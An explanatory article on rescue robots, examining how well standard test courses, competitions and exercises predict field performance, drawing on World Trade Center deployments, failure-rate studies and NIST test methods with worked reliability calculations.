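# Do laboratory tests predict how rescue robots behave in real disasters?

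## What rescue robots do, and what it means for a test to predict their behaviour

Emergency workers use rescue robots to search, inspect or help after a disaster. Some drive on tracks, some fly, some work on or under water, and a few crawl like snakes. The field began in 1995, after an earthquake in Kobe, Japan, and the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Donaldson, in *Professor Robin Murphy*, names Murphy, an American computer scientist, and Satoshi Tadokoro, a Japanese engineer, as the two people credited with founding it. The use of robots at a real disaster first drew wide notice in 2001, at the World Trade Center. Between disasters, engineers measure the robots on standard courses, enter them in competitions and take them to mock emergencies with fire crews, largely because they believe a robot that does well there will do well in a real collapse. How far this is true depends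 on the job, the physical setting and what the test is meant to predict.

### Jobs and machines

Rescue robots are best known for searching voids, the pockets of space between fallen slabs. In the Robohub interview *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies* (2021), Murphy said that a search camera on a pole reaches about 18 feet (5.5 metres), while ground robots have gone more than 60 feet (18 metres) into rubble. Structural engineers also use pictures from inside to see which slab rests on which before anyone pulls one out. Drones take overlapping photographs that software joins into a map, which rescuers use to divide up the site and measure the height of the pile. Other robots carry sensors for gas, heat or radiation into places too dangerous for people. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, underwater robots surveyed more than 10,000 square metres and located over 100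 large objects for removal, according to Schneider and Wildermuth (2019) in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*.

Most uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) that professionals own come from bomb disposal and have tracks, batteries and an arm with a gripper. Snake robots are long, thin and flexible, and suit gaps that a tracked vehicle cannot enter. Uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs), or drones, are mostly commercial models with four or six rotors. For *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues surveyed research from 2014 to early 2018 and interviewed seven experts. They concluded that rescuers seldom use ground robots during a rescue and more often use them for inspection afterwards, whereas they use drones in both phases. One of the experts, the Italian fire chief Emanuele Gissi, reported that his service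 flew more than 2,000 drone missions between 2015 and 2017, and said that ground vehicles had not proved reliable enough for extensive use. A single success rate for all rescue robots would therefore depend heavily on drones, which do not enter the rubble.

Nearly all rescue robots depend on teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance and sees through its sensors. Some are semi-autonomous. For example, a pilot marks a point on a map and the drone flies itself there. According to Murphy (2004) in *Trial by Fire*, every robot at the World Trade Center was teleoperated because the site was more complex than expected, the sensors were limited, and users had doubts about accepting the machines. She had at first assumed that rescue robots would be fully autonomous. She later told Donaldson that disasters differ too much for that, and that an operator must be able to stop the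 robot and work out what is going on. *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres pour retrouver des survivants* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reported that the snake robots that searched rubble in Venezuela after the June 2026 earthquake were also teleoperated.

Rescue robots sometimes have to work without the autonomy developed for them. Two weeks after a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, an explosive, shock-sensitive gas was found in a damaged reactor, and a valve beside it had to be opened from more than 200 metres away. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from the Field* how their team did this with a tracked robot. They had built a box of extra sensors and computers for the robot, with software to support the operator. But the box needed Wi-Fi, which they could not set up over that distance in time, and acid vapour or firefighting water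 could have ruined it. They removed the box and steered using the manufacturer's three cameras. Any laboratory test of the robot with the box attached would therefore have measured a different configuration from the one used at the plant.

### Inside a rubble pile

Engineers use the term "work envelope" for the physical conditions in which a robot operates. Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics* breaks the work envelope of rubble into eight attributes. *Analysis of Interior Rubble Void Spaces at Champlain Towers South Collapse* (Rao, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) lists them as scale, verticality, tortuosity (the number of turns per metre), surface properties, severity of obstacles, accessibility, the number of distinct regions, and constraints unrelated to navigation.

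Their study is a rare attempt to measure the inside of a real pile. Champlain Towers South, a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in June 2021, killing 98 people. The researchers used drone photographs that responders took on four days to build a three-dimensional model for each day. They then stacked the models and examined cross-sections on a grid of 4-metre squares. They found six possible voids in 225 grid positions, but four appeared to be holes made by the excavation. The other two lay under slabs in the part of the building that had pancaked. These voids were 0.82 and 1.14 metres high at their highest points, and 0.23 and 0.26 metres at their lowest. The voids did not join up into tunnels, and none seemed to open to the surface, so a robot would have had to burrow. The measurements are rough because the models were misaligned by about 80 centimetres on average, three times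 the lowest heights. The models also cover only the top layers of the pile.

A void can be too small or too large for a robot. A tracked robot in a void barely wider than itself cannot turn round and has to reverse out. A snake robot that moves by pushing against walls cannot move through a large void because it has nothing to push against. The ground can also change along the robot's route. In the interview on Robohub, Murphy described a robot passing from a concrete floor to shag carpet and then to concrete crushed into sand, with sewage and sprinkler water turning the dust to something like mud. She said the mixture is acidic and corrodes cameras and the parts that move the robot.

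Losing the link to its operator can disable a teleoperated robot as completely as a broken track. Radio fails easily inside buildings and metal structures, and a cable, the usual alternative, snags on debris or on the robot itself, as Schneider and Wildermuth point out. At the chemical plant, the team put two radio repeaters on neighbouring roofs to reach the ground robot. A drone meant to give its operators a second view indoors had to turn back because its signal did not penetrate the building.

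### From the bench to the disaster

Evidence about a robot comes from five kinds of situation, which can be roughly ranked by how realistic they are. The least realistic is the component test, which checks a single part, such as a seal in a dust chamber, a motor under load or a camera in the dark. An engineer can repeat the test many times and change one thing at a time, but it leaves out the rest of the robot and the person driving it.

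The *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a standard test method as an apparatus that others can reproduce, a procedure and a metric. This lets laboratories on different continents compare robots, but *Operational validation of robots for risky environments*, by Doroftei, Matos and colleagues, argues that tests standardised in this way are often far removed from practical operations.

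Competitions have robots perform several tasks in sequence, in rougher settings. At a Chinese national final in October 2026, four-legged robots carried loads over mud and debris, others looked for people in thick smoke, and one entered a container at around 140 degrees Celsius, according to People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026). Luck also affects the results. Doroftei and colleagues observe that the weather and light change between runs and that one untypical mechanical fault can decide a result. They also note that the outcome is often a judgement of quality, where an engineer would want a measurement.

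Competitions mostly leave out the organisational side of a rescue. In *Lessons from robot‐assisted disaster response deployments by the German Rescue Robotics Center*, Surmann, Daun and colleagues reviewed the main competitions and found that none placed the robot teams inside a realistic command structure, and that developers drove their own machines in all of them. Staged exercises, which simulate a disaster with real rescue teams, supply some of what is missing. The German centre runs one every six months, with a firefighter in command, several ground and aerial units, and missions of about half an hour. Such an exercise involves too many people and machines to run fifty times, and the organisers still choose the site and the events.

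Deployment is at the top, and nobody chooses the conditions there. Murphy told Donaldson that a robot must be working within about 20 minutes or its team will not be invited to the next disaster. Nobody can repeat the run or score it against known victim locations. In an exercise, the organisers know where they hid the dummies, so they can count the ones a robot missed. In a real collapse, nobody may ever check a void that an operator reports as empty.

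The ladder is only a rough ordering, because a test can be realistic in some respects and not in others. An exercise can have an authentic chain of command but unrealistic rubble. Murphy warns in the same interview against rebuilding the last disaster in plywood, which is a poor substitute for broken concrete and slurry. A heated container reproduces the heat of a disaster but not the other conditions. Some organisers deliberately combine different rungs. NIST, for example, has held exercises at Disaster City, a training ground in Texas, partly to help correlate its standard tests with the tasks that responders expect to face.

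### Three things a test might predict

A robot's *reliability* is its capacity to keep working under stated conditions for a stated time. The usual measure is the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is operating hours divided by the number of failures, so a robot that runs for 100 hours and fails five times has an MTBF of 20 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of completing a mission of *t* hours without one is e^(−t/MTBF). For a one-hour mission, that chance is 95% with an MTBF of 20 hours and 30% with an MTBF of 50 minutes. The conditions must be stated because the same robot can have an MTBF of 20 hours on a dry floor and 50 minutes in slurry.

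A test's *predictive validity* is how well its scores forecast performance in the setting it is meant to represent. Psychologists developed the idea for school and job examinations. To measure it, an investigator needs a test score and a field result for each of a good number of robots. NIST says of its own test methods that a robot and operator who cannot complete a suitable set of tests will probably fail at the matching field tasks, and that a pair who can complete it are much more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures for either claim.

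*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a system was built or tested and those in which it is used. At the chemical plant, for example, Lichtenfeld and colleagues photographed pliers, a fire extinguisher and a door, all burned almost beyond recognition. Object-recognition software learns from image collections that contain few objects in that state, so the researchers expect it to do worse there, though they have not yet measured by how much.

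People also use tests to predict different things. A fire chief who can buy only one robot needs to know whether the robots that score higher on the course also do better in rubble. An incident commander choosing between sending a robot and sending people needs a success rate. The engineer who will repair the robot needs to know how it will fail, whether through a thrown track, a dead radio or a disoriented operator. A test can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another. It may rank ten robots perfectly while overstating the success rate of every one. It may also get the success rate right by accident but the type of failure wrong, if a robot stalls on the steps in one test run out of ten and loses its radio link in one deployment out of ten.

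An invented example shows how far a score and a field result can drift apart with no fault in the test itself. Robot A succeeds 95% of the time in conditions that its tests cover and 30% of the time in all others. Let *c* be the share of field missions that fall within the covered conditions. Then

field success = *c* × 0.95 + (1 − *c*) × 0.30.

If the tests cover 60% of field conditions, the robot succeeds 69% of the time in the field. If they cover 20%, it succeeds 43% of the time. The test score is 95% in both cases, so repeating the same course, however often, would not show which case applies. A second robot, B, scores lower on the course but performs better in conditions the course doesn't cover.

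| | Test score | Success in untested conditions | Field success if tests cover 60% | Field success if tests cover 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 95% | 30% | 69% | 43% |
| Robot B | 85% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

A scores higher in the test, but B succeeds more often in the field. A would do better in the field only if the tests covered more than 75% of the conditions the robots will meet. Coverage also affects where effort is best spent. With 20% coverage, raising A's test score from 95% to 99% adds less than one percentage point to its field success, while raising its success in untested conditions from 30% to 50% adds 16.

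A test may cover some real conditions only partly. For example, a course may include darkness, a slope and loose ground at separate stations, while a robot at a disaster site may meet all three at once. The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows *c*. Estimating it would require a description of what field sites are like and how often each condition occurs. The eight attributes of rubble are a start on describing the sites, but they don't cover how often each condition occurs.

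### Why direct evidence is scarce

The obvious way to check whether a test predicts behaviour is to compare its scores with field results, but there are few field results. Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014) reports that Murphy documented 34 incidents between 2001 and 2013, a total that combines ground, aerial and marine robots. If one model had been deployed ten times and its true success rate was 69%, the margin of error on the observed rate would be about 29 percentage points either way, wide enough to include the 43% in the worse case above.

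Pooling different robots makes the sample larger but the results harder to interpret, since a drone and a snake robot have very little in common. Even a single model changes from one job to the next. The one at the chemical plant, for example, opened its valve with an extension that the company's locksmiths had made for the purpose. Responders also tend to leave behind the robots they expect to fail, so field results come mostly from machines that looked suitable. A study of predictive validity needs field results from poor scorers just as much, but responders seldom deploy them. Rao and colleagues note that nobody used ground robots to search for survivors at Surfside.

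Missions are poorly recorded because the people who could record them are busy. The images in the Surfside study came from flights that responders made for their own planning, and the researchers did not want to get in the way of the response for the sake of better data. At the chemical plant, the sensor box that would also have recorded the mission was left behind, so Lichtenfeld and colleagues had only a low-quality dash camera. They went back to map the building about a year later, after workers had reinforced parts of it and removed some of the vessels and pipes.

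The number of lives saved, the outcome that matters most to the public, is of little use for checking whether a test predicts how a robot behaves. Of the 98 people who died at Surfside, investigators judged that nine had not died of crush injuries and might have lived if rescuers had reached them quickly. In many collapses there may be no survivors for any robot to find. In an interview with The Conversation, which Robohub reposted in July 2021, Murphy said that no search team anywhere had yet found a living person with a ground robot. Every ground robot of those twenty years would thus have scored zero on a count of survivors found, however well it worked. Investigators have to record instead whether the robot reached the place it was sent to, returned a usable picture and came out again.

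## 2001–2005: the World Trade Center and the first counts of field failures

The twin towers of the World Trade Center in New York collapsed on 11 September 2001 after hijackers crashed airliners into them. The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), newly formed under retired army officer John Blitch, responded within six hours, and its first robots went into service around midnight. This was the first known use of robots for urban search and rescue, the search of collapsed buildings for trapped people. Murphy's team from the University of South Florida searched alongside three other teams and also kept the video and field notes.

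### Eight voids in eleven days

According to Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues in *Search and Rescue Robotics*, seventeen kinds of robot were available, but only three models worked on the pile during the rescue phase, which ended on 21 September. Rescuers travelled to the site by bus and left behind any robot too big for the luggage bay or a seat. Most voids were less than a metre across. The federal rescue teams also turned down the Packbot because it was obviously still a prototype, although it would have moved better in the larger voids.

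Two of the three models were Inuktuns, tracked robots the size of a shoebox, designed to inspect pipes and air ducts. Each weighed 4.5 kilograms, moved at less than 8 centimetres a second and received power and commands through a cable, or tether. The third was the Solem, a 15-kilogram bomb-disposal robot with a radio link.

CRASAR's teams went out eight times in those eleven days. Their robots entered the rubble on four of those outings and inspected eight voids in all, routinely going in 5 to 20 metres. According to Murphy, the pole cameras at the site saw only about 2 metres into a void, less than half the reach she gave for such cameras in 2021, and many melted in the fires. Dogs were also of limited help because the fire interfered with the scent. The robots found about ten sets of human remains and no survivors.

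An average run lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds and the longest just under 25 minutes. The short runs surprised Murphy's team, which had trained in rooms and standing buildings, where there was far more to search. Many of the New York voids were the insides of hollow steel beams, 30 by 60 centimetres in cross-section and over 10 metres long. Fire had destroyed the carpets and furniture that usually obstruct a robot, and the towers had no structural concrete to break into chunks. Murphy therefore considered the voids easier than ordinary rubble, though still far harder than NIST's test course for rescue robots. Blitch and Murphy's team had helped to run a competition on that course the same summer. Murphy, Blitch and Casper (2002), in *AAAI/RoboCup-2001 Urban Search and Rescue Events*, concluded that most of the competition's rules had matched reality, but that the course and the competitors' designs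 had "missed the mark".

The worst loss came on the night of 16 September. A crane had opened a set of tunnels, and the team had 20 minutes before the cranes restarted, so it sent the Solem, the fastest of the three models. Seven minutes into the run, as the robot was on its way back, the radio link failed for good. The operators pulled on the safety rope, but it broke, and they never recovered the robot. Platt writes instead, in *The Use of Robots as a Search Tool*, that a steel reinforcing bar caught the robot and that it fell to a lower level when the rope broke. Platt led an army team that arrived a week later, and Murphy disputes his article's account of the days before his team arrived.

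Two nights later, both Inuktun models failed in the same void, one after the other. The crew had to fetch a third robot from four miles away for parts to repair them. The crew spent 13 minutes of that 12-hour shift searching. Murphy reports that a piece of metal jammed between track and body on these robots, and that a rubber track came off, probably because heat had softened it. On another run, a tether tangled in reinforcing bars, and rescuers retrieved the robot when they entered the void themselves.

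From 24 September the work shifted to recovery and inspecting the foundations, and crews began lowering robots 18 to 21 metres on their tethers. Platt reports that tracks melted, that the gears moving the cameras stripped, and that water pumped onto the debris set fire to the exposed wiring of the last working Inuktun. Only two robots avoided major repairs. They were the Talon, which was larger than any robot used in the rescue phase, and a rebuilt Solem with wider tracks and added tether control.

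### How remotely driven robots could perform "well"

Murphy wrote that the robots "performed all their tasks well", but she also listed the failures above and reported that people had steered every robot throughout. These statements are compatible because she judged the robots chiefly by whether rescuers accepted them, and because the task was narrow. A robot had to look into a void that rescuers had chosen and show, better than a camera on a pole could, whether there was a victim or a way down to the basement.

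People made up for much of what the robots could not do. Besides the operator, each robot needed someone to handle its tether. Mark Micire, a member of Murphy's team who analysed the videotapes, found that the handler pulled the line nearly eight times per run to prevent tangles and about nine times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the rubble. The robot received this help more than twice a minute, and would have scored much lower on the same runs if judged by itself. Even with the help, robots spent about 9% of a run stuck on top of debris or in the wrong configuration, and something blocked the camera for 18% of it.

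The unexpected complexity of the site was only one obstacle to autonomy. Neither the Inuktuns nor the Solem had an interface through which a computer could drive them. Murphy's laboratory had once built one for the Inuktuns, but it had broken. The Urban, an early version of the Packbot, had better software, which could detect that the robot had flipped over and set it upright. Other programs, which researchers had demonstrated at a fire academy a year earlier, picked out skin colour, heat and movement for the operator. But researchers could not readily move the software to the Packbot, and rescuers did not want the Packbot on the pile. The demonstration could not predict performance in New York because nobody used the tested system in the rubble.

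Responders also preferred direct control. In CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), Murphy explained that they want to see what the robot sees in real time so they can change the plan when something unexpected appears. Before 2001, researchers had mostly regarded remote control as a stopgap until they could write autonomous programs.

A video frame from inside a beam counts against the favourable verdict. It shows a torso, a head and a hand, but rescuers on site watched the recording repeatedly and identified only the torso. Firefighters in Florida noticed the head and hand when they reviewed the tapes later. Murphy says nobody can calculate how often this happened, because nobody knows what was in the voids. A robot may therefore have reached its void and returned a usable picture while the search still failed. Murphy had also led one of the teams in the operation she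 was assessing.

### Counting failures

Jennifer Carlson, a student of Murphy's, set out to replace such judgements with numbers. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) reports the failures of 13 robots, of seven models from three manufacturers, over two years of use in various environments. Their mean time between failures (MTBF) averaged 8 hours, and their availability, the share of time a robot is fit for use, was below 50%. Among the field robots, the platform (the body and its moving parts) caused 42% of failures and the control system caused 29%.

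A year later, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, had data on 15 robots over three years. The MTBF had risen to 24 hours, but availability only to 54%. The control system was now the commonest source of failure, at 32%, with the mechanical platform second. Engineers usually calculate availability as

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean downtime per failure).

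If both measures count the same kind of hours, an MTBF of 24 hours and an availability of 54% imply that a robot was out of action for about 20 hours after each failure, compared with a little over 8 hours in the earlier figures. The robots would then have broken down a third as often but taken more than twice as long to return to work, which may be why the large gain in MTBF hardly changed how often a robot was ready.

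Carlson and Murphy (2005) looked beyond their own robots in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, which pooled ten studies covering 15 models. One study covered the World Trade Center, another covered 13 robots in regular use over two years, and the other eight were field tests by an army evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri. The mean time between failures (MTBF) ranged from 6 to 20 hours. In one of the army tests, robots failed 35 times in 32 days. The main cause of failure differed from study to study. In one, half the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, such as tracks and arms. In another, 54% were in the control system.

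Carlson's master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), drew on 13 studies and classified 44 representative failures. These four publications share much of their data, so they are not independent measurements of robot reliability.

### Sorting the failures

Carlson and Murphy classified failures by cause, impact and whether they could be repaired. The cause is either physical or human. They grouped physical failures by the part of the robot system that failed, such as the effectors, the control system or the communications. A human failure is a mistake if the person chose the wrong action, and a slip if the person meant to do the right thing but carried it out badly. The impact depends on whether the robot could continue its task, and a terminal failure ends the mission. A failure is repairable in the field if the crew can fix it with the tools and parts it has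 there.

The thrown track in New York was a physical failure of the effectors. It stopped the search, but the crew could fix it once a replacement arrived. The loss of the Solem was terminal and beyond repair, but accounts of its cause differ. Murphy says the communications failed, while Platt says the robot became stuck.

The New York videotapes also showed human failures. Casper and Murphy (2003) used the data in *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response*, the first study of how people and robots worked together in a real rescue. Experienced operators spent about 10% of each Inuktun run adjusting the headlights, although they knew that the camera would automatically cancel out the change. They told the researchers that they were trying anything to get a better view. Adjusting the headlights was a mistake, while oversteering into an obstacle, which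 happened about once in every four runs, was a slip. Slips were also more common than mistakes in Carlson's thesis. Murphy later examined human error across many more deployments.

The thesis also reports that crews could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field, in the studies that recorded this. But in one study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until someone made the repair, so being able to fix a robot in the field is of little help when the cranes restart in 20 minutes.

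Investigators also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a later review that builds partly on this work, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault puts the robot into a bad state, which is called the error, and the failure is the resulting departure from correct behaviour. If Murphy is right about the thrown track, heat was the fault, the track off its wheels was the error and the interrupted search was the failure. An investigator who counts only interrupted missions will report a longer MTBF than one who counts every loose track. Carlson attributes the range of 6 to 20 hours to such differences in criteria.

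### From failure rate to mission

An incident commander needs to know whether a robot will last through the job. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of getting through *t* hours without one is exp(−*t*/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures. With the 2003 average of 8 hours, that chance is 78% for a two-hour mission and 22% for a 12-hour shift.

| Chance of no failure | MTBF 6 hours | MTBF 8 hours | MTBF 20 hours | MTBF 24 hours |
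|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-minute search of a void | 98.1% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 2-hour mission | 72% | 78% | 90% | 92% |
| 12-hour shift | 14% | 22% | 55% | 61% |

These figures assume that the robot works at the start. If availability is 50%, the chance that a robot is ready when called and then runs for two hours without failing is 0.5 × 78%, or 39%. But a failure need not end the mission. If a crew can fix two-thirds of failures on the spot and has time to do so, a robot with an 8-hour MTBF averages 24 hours between failures that the crew cannot fix, and its chance of getting through a 12-hour shift rises to 61%.

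The assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful because parts wear out, and a robot driving into a hot void becomes more likely to fail with every metre. Carlson and colleagues found that the time between failures varied so widely that they warned against using their averages to predict future failures. Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu (2005), in *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, proposed letting the failure rate change with operating conditions. In the simplest version, the planner divides the time spent in each condition by the MTBF for that condition and adds up the results. Suppose a robot has an MTBF of 20 hours on a dry floor and 50 minutes in slurry. Fifty minutes on the floor contribute 0.04 and ten minutes in slurry contribute 0.20, so the chance of no failure is exp(−0.24), or 79%.

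Robots at the World Trade Center failed far more often than the general average would suggest. With an MTBF of 8 hours, about one seven-minute search in 70 should end in failure. In New York, at least three of roughly nine runs did, the Solem's and those of the two Inuktuns on 18–19 September. The robots spent about an hour in total inside the voids, which gives an MTBF of about 20 minutes. Three failures are too few for a precise estimate, but if the true MTBF had been even 6 hours, the chance of three or more failures in one hour would have been below one in a thousand.

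The MTBF depends heavily on which hours count as operating time. The robots spent most of their time waiting, often switched on so that they could start at once. If all four 12-hour shifts in which they entered the rubble are counted, the same three failures give an MTBF of 16 hours, well within the published range.

Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu (2005), in *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, asked which robot team would complete a set of tasks with a given probability at the lowest cost. If two robots each have a 22% chance of lasting a shift and fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is about 40%. But two robots sent into the same void meet the same heat and scrap metal, as the two Inuktuns did, so their failures are not independent and a spare helps less than this calculation implies.

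### What the counts leave out

Eight of the ten pooled studies were tests for which the army office chose the sites and tasks, and only one study covered a disaster. The range of 6 to 20 hours therefore comes mostly from robots on military trials. The counts also don't measure whether a mission succeeded. A robot that ran without a fault would have a perfect score even if it passed a victim nobody noticed. The published summaries give no separate test scores for the same robots, so they cannot show whether tests predict field reliability.

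Two deployments in 2005 showed how much a reliability figure can depend on the ground. In January, a mudslide buried part of La Conchita, a small town in California, and CRASAR brought a waterproofed successor to one of the New York Inuktuns. Murphy and colleagues report that it failed after two minutes on its first run, when a root in the wet soil pushed a track off, and after four minutes on its second, when thick shag carpet in an intact upper storey did the same. The track design came from machines built for smooth ventilation ducts, and neither the manufacturer nor CRASAR had discovered how serious the weakness was, because nobody had tested the robot adequately in realistic conditions. Later that year, after Hurricane Katrina, a Florida rescue team used the same model in an apartment building in Biloxi, Mississippi, that was unsafe to enter, and the robot completed its search on a smooth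 linoleum floor.

This robot would have passed a waterproofing test in all three places. A trial on carpet would have exposed the fault in minutes and at almost no cost, but only if someone had thought of carpet as a hazard.

### Newer figures

Robots have become more reliable since then, although the newer numbers come from easier settings and are hard to compare with the old ones. *Results of the Survey* (2017), which asked developers of robots and other intelligent systems about failures, notes that failure rates are rarely available. Respondents who gave a high mean time between failures had included idle time, although the question specified operating time only. The survey left the environment off its list of causes because a difficult environment is not a defect in the robot, but eight respondents wrote it in.

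In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) had a four-legged Spot robot patrol a robotics test facility in England for 49 days. It walked autonomously, using a map the team had made beforehand by driving it around the building. People had to intervene 25 times, 12 of them for minor reasons, and the more serious interventions were 78 hours apart on average. That interval is roughly ten times the 2003 average, but it must include time on the charging dock, because 13 intervals of 78 hours account for most of the 1,176 hours in 49 days. One fault appeared only after the robot had been running for a long time, so a short acceptance trial would have missed it.

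The causes of failure may have changed more than the rate. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 faults on 22 of 96 robots that pooled what they learned, over 9,834 task attempts. Nineteen faults began in the computers or the network, for example when a machine ran out of memory. Only nine began in the hardware, whereas the platform was the largest source of failures in the field robots of 2003. The computer and network faults lasted a median of 15 minutes, which is a small interruption to a day of collecting data but more than twice as long as the average search of a void in New York.

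## Standard test courses since 2000 and what a pass on them shows

A test course might have revealed the weakness of the robot that threw its tracks at La Conchita in 2005. NIST's engineers had been building such courses since 2000. The courses break a rescue into small tasks, such as crossing uneven ground or reading a label in the dark, and the robot repeats each task many times. A pass is good evidence that the robot can do the task on that apparatus, but it is much less certain what a pass implies about its performance in rubble.

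### From a mock ruin to published standards

The first course was a portable imitation of a collapsed building. NIST (2000) planned to show it that July in Austin, Texas, at the first competition for search-and-rescue robots, and then in Melbourne at RoboCup, an international robotics championship. In *A Standard Test Course for Urban Search and Rescue Robots*, Jacoff, Messina and Evans (2000) saw that scorers would find it difficult to separate the merits of a robot's "mind" from those of its body and to allow for the people helping it.

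A mock ruin is hard to reproduce exactly, and as late as 2007 no standards provided valid, repeatable measurements of rescue robots. NIST (2007) wrote that it could therefore give public agencies little or no guidance on buying or using them. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had started funding work on standard tests in 2004. Federal rescue teams supplied more than 100 requirements for 13 categories of robot. For each requirement, NIST chose something to measure and built a prototype apparatus, which responders tried out at exercises and researchers at competitions. A committee of ASTM International, a standards body, then voted on the result. Developers, responders and test administrators are equally represented on the committee. According to NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots*, a project page updated in September 2025, the project has developed more than 50 test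 methods, and more than 20 of them are now standards.

The process starts from what responders ask for, so it can miss hazards that nobody mentions. DHS acknowledged in 2007 that the standards did not cover uses outside the stated requirements, such as work in certain kinds of extreme weather. Some tests address known causes of breakdown. One uses gravel because small stones can pack into a robot's sprockets, belts and tracks, according to ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility* (2017). But the 14 mobility tests listed in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) include neither carpet nor mud, the two surfaces that stopped the robot at La Conchita.

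### Crossing a field of posts

The stepfield, which dates from 2003, was NIST's first idea for a standard terrain. It is a floor of square posts, each 10 centimetres across, packed side by side in a set pattern. In the 2011 edition of the standard, the posts have five heights, from 10 to 50 centimetres. A robot crossing them pitches, rolls and loses grip, and may tip over. The lane's width depends on where the buyer expects to use the robot. A 60-centimetre lane represents the inside of a bus or a house, and a 2.4-metre lane represents a car park.

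The operator works out of sight and hearing of the robot and relies entirely on its cameras and controls. The developer chooses this operator, who may practise on the course beforehand, because NIST wants to record the robot's best performance. The operator drives a figure of eight around two barriers, or zigzags to the far end of the lane and reverses back. The run counts as one repetition if the robot returns across the centre line without a fault. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (2020) lists three main faults: disturbing the apparatus so that someone has to repair it, leaving the lane, and receiving any help by sight, sound or touch. A full trial has 10 to 30 repetitions and takes about a minute per repetition. The main result is the number of successful repetitions, with speed as a secondary measure. ASTM sets no minimum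 performance for a rescue robot, so each fire service or bomb squad decides what it needs.

The ban on help makes the test stricter than the work at the World Trade Center, where people pulled on the robots' tethers more than twice a minute. The test is more lenient in other ways. If a robot gets stuck, the operator can walk over, return it to the start and spend up to ten minutes repairing it with basic tools, tape and cable ties, which nobody could have done inside a void in New York. The terrain is also meant to be only moderately difficult. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Symmetric Stepfields Terrains* (2020) describes it as representing "modest outdoor terrain complexity or indoor debris within confined areas".

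### Reading a chart through the robot's camera

The visual acuity test works like an optician's eye test, except that the operator sees the chart through the robot's camera and a screen. The chart has rows of progressively smaller rings, each with a gap on one side. The administrator sets the lighting to office brightness or almost complete darkness. The operator calls out the direction of each gap from the remote station, and the administrator checks the answers. The smallest row the operator reads correctly gives a score that NIST can compare with average human eyesight. There are separate charts for near and distant vision.

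A good score rules out one cause of a missed victim, a picture too coarse to show the person, but the operator may still fail to recognise what is in the picture. In the test, the operator knows that every ring has a gap and only has to say where it is. The rescuers in New York who overlooked a head and a hand in a video frame had no such knowledge of what to look for.

Another NIST test comes closer to that problem. The operator searches a maze for 20 targets from a random starting point, and NIST counts how many the operator finds and how many of those the operator identifies correctly. In charts from 2011 covering 16 robots, operators found between 65% and 100% of the targets, with a median of 90%. They correctly identified between 26% and 100% of the targets they found, with a median of about 70%. The robots therefore differed much more in how well their operators could identify targets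 than in how well they could find them, which a test of driving alone would not have shown.

### What the repetitions prove

NIST describes a pass as evidence of 80% reliability with 80% confidence, so a robot with a true success rate of 80% per repetition should pass at most one time in five. A robot passes if it succeeds in all of its first ten repetitions. If it fails any of them, it does ten more and passes if it has failed only once in the 20. Otherwise it continues to 30 and passes with no more than three failures in total.

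If the repetitions are independent, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time has an 11% chance (0.8^10) of succeeding ten times in ten, and a 12% chance of failing no more than three times in 30. Because the rule gives the robot several chances to pass, its overall chance of passing is just under 20%, so the rule only just meets its own standard.

NIST also lets a robot attempt a test as many times as needed, though every trial after the first must run to 30 repetitions. Developers may withhold the results of an unsuccessful trial. The last column of the table shows how much two further attempts help.

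| True success rate per repetition | Chance of 10 out of 10 | Chance of at least 27 out of 30 | Chance of passing NIST's rule in one trial | Chance of passing within three trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 80% | 11% | 12% | 20% | 38% |
| 90% | 35% | 65% | 70% | 96% |
| 95% | 60% | 94% | 95% | over 99% |

The rule is good at rejecting poor robots but less good at telling adequate ones from excellent ones, because a robot that fails one time in ten will nearly always pass within three trials. The test form records the trial number, so a careful buyer can see any earlier attempts.

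Even a perfect score leaves doubt about a robot's reliability. A robot that fails 9.5% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing 30 repetitions without a failure, so after 30 straight successes the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 9.5%. After ten, it is 26%. Demonstrating 95% reliability at the same confidence would take 59 straight successes, and 99% reliability would take 299, or about five hours of continuous driving on the stepfield at one repetition a minute.

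Whether a failure is tolerable also depends on the setting. NIST's guide contains an invented record of a robot climbing stairs. The robot's right track comes off on the seventh repetition, it flips over on the 13th, and its camera falls off on the 28th. It still passes, with 27 successes out of 30, but in a collapsed building the first failure could have ended the search.

A rescue also combines tasks that the tests measure separately. Suppose a robot must climb stairs, cross debris, open a door, keep its radio link and read a label. If it succeeds at each task 80% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it will complete all five 33% of the time. At 95% for each task, the figure rises to 77%.

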